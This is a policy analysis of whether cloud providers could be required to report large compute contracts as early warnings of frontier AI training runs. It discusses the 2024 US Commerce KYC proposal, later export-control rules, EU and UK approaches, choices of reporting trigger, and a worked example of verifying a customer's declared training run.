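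A company that trains AI on its own chips would be reporting on itself. Oracle and OpenAI each hold a copy of their chip rental contract and have reasons to keep accurate accounts, but Google alone decides which chips to assign to DeepMind, records the decision and would send the report. Heim and colleagues warn in the same paper that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results are growing. This is partly why they wanted cloud providers to act as intermediaries, which in-house developers don't have.

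Outside evidence can show that a company is lying about the size of its chip fleet, but it is much less useful for checking how the company divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents operating at the end of 2025. The low and high estimates of DeepMind's share differ by 1.2 million H100 equivalents, enough for about 32 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each. Google could misreport DeepMind's use by that much without contradicting any public estimate.

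Random inspections would help, and Heim and colleagues list spot checks among the tools governments had yet to develop. An inspector could pick a cluster and a month and compare the company's internal record with its telemetry. But the company also controls the machines that produce the telemetry, so it could forge the readings.

Stock market rules partly make up for the lack of a contract. Epoch AI is relatively confident in its figures for Colossus because many of them rest on specific statements by SpaceX, which is now a listed company and can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. Those statements cover the chips SpaceX owns and the capacity it rents to others. SpaceX doesn't publish a list of training runs, which investors don't need.

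## Attaching a reporting duty to the contract

No government seems to require cloud providers to report customers who reserve enough accelerators for a frontier run. The United States came closest in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that providers report some of these deals. Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized the rule, but the proposal is still the most detailed draft of a reporting duty tied to the contract.

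### What the 2024 proposal required

Section 7.308 of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would make an American provider report any deal with a foreign person that "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model with abilities useful to hackers. The word "could" makes the rule relevant to capacity contracts. A provider rarely knows at signing what a customer will train, but it can calculate the compute budget and, from that, what the customer could train.

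Commerce gave four examples. In the first, a foreign company signs an agreement with an American provider to train a model that meets the rule's technical conditions. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, which it has reason to believe will be used to train such a model. A provider that followed this example would also consider customers who pay no cash. In the third, a model that seems too small at first turns out, after training starts, to meet the conditions. In the fourth, the provider's machines are in another company's building, and the provider, not the landlord, has to report.

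The first example is easier than most real cases because the provider already has the model's specifications. A normal capacity contract lists the number of chips, the site and the dates. The table compares what the report had to include with what a provider would probably know when it signs.

| Item in the report | Known at signing? |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and ultimate owners | Yes, mostly from the credit check |
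| Means of payment | Yes |
| IP addresses used to manage the account | Not until the customer logs in |
| Estimated operations in the run | Only the upper limit |
| Expected start and completion dates of the run | Only the dates of the reservation |
| Type of accelerator | Yes |
| Protection of the trained model, and security breaches in the past four years | Only if the customer tells the provider |

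The provider must report within 15 days of the deal, or of learning that the deal is covered. Foreign resellers have 15 days to report to the American provider, which must pass the report on within 30 days of the deal. If Commerce asks for more information, the provider has another 15 days to answer.

A 15-day reporting deadline is very short for a contract like the one Oracle signed with OpenAI in spring 2024. The first run that the public can tie to Abilene probably started at least 16 months later, so nobody could have reported its start date or number of operations by the deadline with any confidence. The provider must also certify that the report is "true, correct, and complete". It must correct a report that was inaccurate when filed, but it is unclear whether that includes an honest forecast that later proves wrong.

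### Gaps in the proposal

The duty covered only foreign customers, which excluded almost every known frontier developer. Of the 13 models with at least 3 × 10^25 operations listed earlier, only GLM-4-Plus came from a developer outside the United States, and it was probably trained in China, so the rule would probably not have produced a report on any of them. American developers had a separate duty to report their own large runs under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep records on American customers too, so that the government could check those reports.

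A provider also had to report a covered deal only if it had "knowledge" of it. Commerce borrowed the term from US export law, where it includes awareness that something is highly probable and can extend to people who deliberately avoid finding out. Ignoring obvious signs was therefore risky for a provider. But section 7.308 didn't require the provider to ask what the capacity was for, so an honest provider might have nothing to report if the customer didn't volunteer it.

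The proposal set no size threshold of its own, and Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions later. In the meantime, Executive Order 14110 supplied a default threshold of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s. The example run would have used more than 10^26 operations, but its 37,000 H100s would have been too slow to meet the speed condition. A developer could have stayed below the threshold by training more slowly on a smaller cluster.

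### Objections and replies

Commerce heard the general objections to identity checks in 2021, when it received 21 comments on an earlier notice. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), summarises them. Most commenters expected the checks to burden providers. Some thought skilled hackers would evade the checks, and others feared that the threat of account bans would push foreign customers to non-American providers.

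Responses to the 2024 text, which added AI reporting, raised more specific objections. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, advised Commerce to get customer identification working and bring in allies before requiring AI reports.

The advice about allies is convincing, since a customer with a nine-figure order has good reason to compare providers in several countries. The case for delaying AI reports until identity checks work is weaker. The proposal required providers to check every foreign customer, including those on free trials, while AI reports would cover a small number of buyers whose finances the provider already examines. A government could require reports on those buyers first and leave the general checks until later.

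BSA, a trade group for business software companies, asked for a high threshold, and a literal reading of "could result in" shows why. With 16-bit numbers and chips running at full speed throughout, 10^26 operations take only about 28 million H100-hours. That is just over a third of the 79 million in the example, and no real run keeps its chips at full speed. At 40 million H100-hours, the threshold suggested earlier for a closer look, a provider would report fewer customers with no realistic chance of completing such a run. The drawback of a higher threshold is that the government would not learn about models like most of Anthropic's, which used 10^26 operations or fewer.

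The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal gave providers no workable standard. The criticism is fair, because the proposal left its technical conditions for later and made the duty depend on what the provider knew about a customer's model. A threshold in accelerator-hours, adjusted for chip speed, would largely solve the problem, because any provider can calculate an order's total from the order form. Customers could split their orders to stay under the threshold, so the provider would have to add up the reservations of all companies with the same owner.

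Some of the criticism concerned only the general identity checks. Heim and colleagues note that a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had criticized these checks as ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers abroad. The scheme Heim and colleagues propose avoids much of that burden because it covers only customers large enough to train frontier models.

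### What US law requires now

The proposal's identity checks implemented President Trump's order of January 2021. Its AI reports, required by section 7.308, implemented Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports but not for the identity checks.

Neither part seems to have become law. In 2025, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg listed the trade rules on Commerce's agenda. The cloud proposal was not among those expected, completed or withdrawn. Its absence is weak evidence of what happened to the proposal, because the list covers only rules that affect international trade.

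Since then, the government has mostly relied on export controls, which for years had little to do with cloud contracts. The Commerce Department decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The table lists the main attempts to change the rules on chips and remote access.

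| Measure | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Licences for chip exports to most of the world | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Exporters to China must list certain remote cloud users | Issued as a final rule |
| Draft rule on worldwide chip permits | US approval for AI chip exports to any country | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
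| Remote-access bill | Export controls that include remote access | Passed the House |
| Cloud Security Act | Lets providers report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve certain foreign companies | In force |

The January 2026 rule made it easier to get a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, but it set conditions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe how the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures prevent unauthorised remote access. They must also list the intended remote users in countries that include Belarus, China and Cuba. The seller therefore has to find out who will rent the machines before it ships them.

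Two months later, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for AI chips exported anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports.

The November rule goes furthest. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in certain places, including Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

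The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s or 300 Blackwell chips. In 90 days at 35% of peak, either group could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the example run. The rule therefore applies to much smaller amounts of computing than the 2024 proposal would have, but it covers far fewer customers.

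A provider can't avoid the threshold by spreading the customer across sites if the sites operate as one. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its use, for example by taking on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

Commerce expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including their indirect owners, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A data centre's capacity contracts are the obvious place to start. This duty differs from the one in section 7.308 because its purpose is to establish where the customer's parent company is based, and it doesn't require a report on any training run.

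The Megaspeed case shows why the government wants to know who will use chips before they ship. The Singapore-based company rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and officials inspected Megaspeed's sites. The criminal investigation was still under way in November 2026.

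Of the two bills in the table, the Cloud Security Act is closer to a reporting duty, but it would allow, not require, providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers are most likely to report voluntarily when they are already suspicious, so the reports would add little information about ordinary large orders. The voluntary 2026 US framework for early access to models gives no warning of a training run, because the government sees a model only once it exists.

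### The EU, the UK and China

The European Union has the nearest equivalent, but the duty falls on the developer rather than the cloud provider. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble justifies the early deadline by noting that developers have to allocate computing power in advance. European lawmakers thus accepted part of the argument for treating contracts as early signs of training runs.

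The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report figures such as energy use and data traffic for environmental reasons, according to Heim and colleagues. This threshold is very low, equal to about 350 H100s with their servers, so the reports should include almost every site that could matter. However, the reports don't include customers' names, and a yearly energy figure isn't enough to identify a training run.

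The UK has relied mainly on voluntary agreements with developers to test their models. China requires companies to register many AI services before offering them to the public, so the duty falls on the developer after most of the training is done. Neither country seems to make cloud providers report large reservations.

### Choosing what sets off a report

A better rule would specify which event makes a report due. The 2024 proposal left some doubt about this. Its definition of a transaction includes deals that are only "proposed", but its example refers to a signed agreement, and the 15-day reporting period starts on the date the transaction occurs. The table compares four possible triggers.

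| Trigger | How early | False alarms | Work for the provider | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Earliest, by an unknown margin | Very many | Log every serious request for a quote | Reveals plans the customer may drop |
| Signing | From under a month to about 22 months before a run | Many, since most capacity has other uses | One form per large contract | Reveals the customer, the capacity and the dates |
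| First large delivery | Days to months before a run | Fewer, since cancelled orders have dropped out | One more form, using the delivery schedule | Reveals near-term training plans |
| Measured use | Only after a run starts | Few about size, but the total includes other work | Continuous metering | Reveals how the customer uses its machines |

Inquiries are a poor trigger for a reporting duty. A developer that asks five providers for a quote would cause five reports about one run, four of them from providers that didn't get the contract. Companies would also learn to keep early conversations vague. Providers could keep draft reservations on file in case an investigator needs them, but there is little reason to send them to a government.

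A trigger based on measured use has the opposite weakness, because a threshold of 10^26 operations would lead to a report on the example run only on the day it ends. A lower threshold would lead to an earlier report, but it would also cover many customers doing routine work.

Reporting works best when it is required at both signing and delivery. At signing, the provider knows the customer and the amount of capacity but can seldom say much about the run. By the first delivery large enough for a run, the customer usually has a plan. A short notice at signing could therefore contain only the customer's identity, the capacity and the dates. A fuller declaration, with the purpose and the estimated number of operations, would follow before the provider hands over the machines. If the machines are already installed, as they were at Colossus 1, the customer would have to supply both at once.

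For Oracle and OpenAI, this would have meant a notice in spring 2024 and a declaration around June 2025, when the first racks arrived. One declaration would not have been enough, since OpenAI seems to have used the same capacity for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Declarations could expire after six months, so that customers have to update them even without signing a new contract. A renewal in December 2025 would probably have fallen between the starts of the two runs.

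A rule like this would cost little per contract because the provider already has most of the information. It would still produce false alarms, as most large orders are not for frontier training. These would be tolerable if the only consequence were a form, but much less so if a notice automatically delayed delivery, since a customer renting 37,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour each pays about $2 million for every idle day.

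### One customer from order to expansion

To illustrate the identity check, declaration and telemetry that Heim and colleagues propose, suppose a French developer asks an American provider for 15,000 Blackwell chips for 180 days, at a price of $260 million to $320 million.

The provider first checks the order against its threshold for a closer look, which is 40 million H100-hours. The order is for 65 million accelerator-hours, or 162 million H100-hours after adjusting for the faster chip, about four times the threshold. At 35% of peak performance, that provides 2 × 10^26 operations. The customer could therefore complete a run of 10^26 operations with about half the capacity, and the provider begins the identity check before anyone signs the contract.

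The provider finds that a fund in Hong Kong owns 30% of the developer. Under the 2024 proposal, a beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would have to trace the fund to the people behind it and record how it resolved any discrepancy. If it couldn't, it might refuse the account or restrict it while it kept investigating.

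A minority stake wouldn't by itself bring the developer under the November 2026 rule, which depends on where the ultimate parent is based. But if the chips were in a data centre outside the United States, the provider would want to be sure that the fund didn't control the developer, since the order is 50 times the rule's threshold.

Before delivery, the developer declares that it will use 10,000 chips for one training run of 6 × 10^25 operations and the other 5,000 for experiments and serving users. The provider can check the declaration with the usual formula. At 35% of peak, 10,000 Blackwell chips would take about 80 days to perform that many operations, which fits the contract. The declared run is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the provider could also ask for proof that the developer has notified the European Commission. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest requiring proof of notice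 to the US government before a provider grants access.

Two weeks after the start, the provider's telemetry shows all 15,000 chips running a single job. At that rate, the job will pass the declared 6 × 10^25 operations on day 53 and reach 10^26 on day 88. The provider has more than two months before the job reaches 10^26 to ask why. The developer might have changed its plan for an ordinary reason, such as having fewer users than it expected. If so, it can file a new declaration. If the developer refuses to explain, the provider can refer the case to the regulator.

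The provider should look at the rate of computing as well as the total number of operations. Heim and colleagues point out that a developer could train part of a model with one provider and then move to another. If the French developer spent 45 days with each of two providers, each would see only about 5 × 10^25 operations. But each would also see 15,000 chips running one job, enough to reach 10^26 operations within three months.

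On day 60, the developer asks for another 4,000 chips for the remaining 120 days. That order is 29 million H100-hours, below the threshold on its own. Added to the existing contract, it raises the compute budget to about 2.4 × 10^26 operations, so the provider asks for a new declaration. Under the 2024 proposal, a deal similarly became reportable if a later change meant that it could result in a large model.

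The contract has to allow all this. Some contracts restrict the provider's access to telemetry, and Heim and colleagues say that providers should state in their terms what measurements they collect and how they use them. A clause requiring accurate declarations would also give the provider grounds to suspend service if the customer lied. Without that clause, a provider that cut off a $300 million customer over a suspicious power reading could easily end up in court.

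This procedure works for customers who rent. It does nothing about developers who train on their own companies' chips.

### Confidentiality and competition

Many large providers compete with their customers, so the declaration is more sensitive than the order. Amazon already knows how many chips Anthropic has reserved. From a declaration, it would also learn roughly when Anthropic plans to train its next model and how large that model will be.

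The developer could send its declaration directly to the regulator and give the provider only a receipt. That keeps the developer's plans confidential, but then the provider can't compare them with what it observes. A compromise would be to tell the provider only the largest number of chips the developer intends to use for one job. In the French example, the provider would have been told 10,000, which is all it needed to notice the discrepancy.

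Chips may eventually make some of this easier. Heim and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, which are protected areas in processors such as the H100 that can prove a fact about a job without revealing its code or data. A developer could use one to prove how many operations a training run took. In 2024, methods for applying this to training runs were still at an early stage, and nobody had fully tested them in commercial use.

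The regulator's own files are another risk. A list of planned frontier runs would interest foreign intelligence services and stock traders, and the 2024 proposal would have added each customer's recent security breaches. A government could reduce the danger by leaving IP addresses and breach histories out of the notice at signing. The regulator can ask about security later if it has a reason.

Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition, because it would apply only to large providers and to customers spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The market has since become more varied. Boost Run, a small provider that may have no compliance team, has a contract worth half a billion dollars. A standard form and a calculator for accelerator-hours would help it more than an exemption, which would encourage developers to place their orders with small providers.

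A large customer could also avoid the duty by renting from a provider in a country without one. This is the best argument for CSET's advice to involve allies, and Heim and colleagues also say their scheme depends on other countries adopting it. The November 2026 rule requires licences for American chips anywhere in the world, and the US government could attach a reporting duty to those licences. Foreign companies would then have to report their customers to Washington, however, and allied governments might object.
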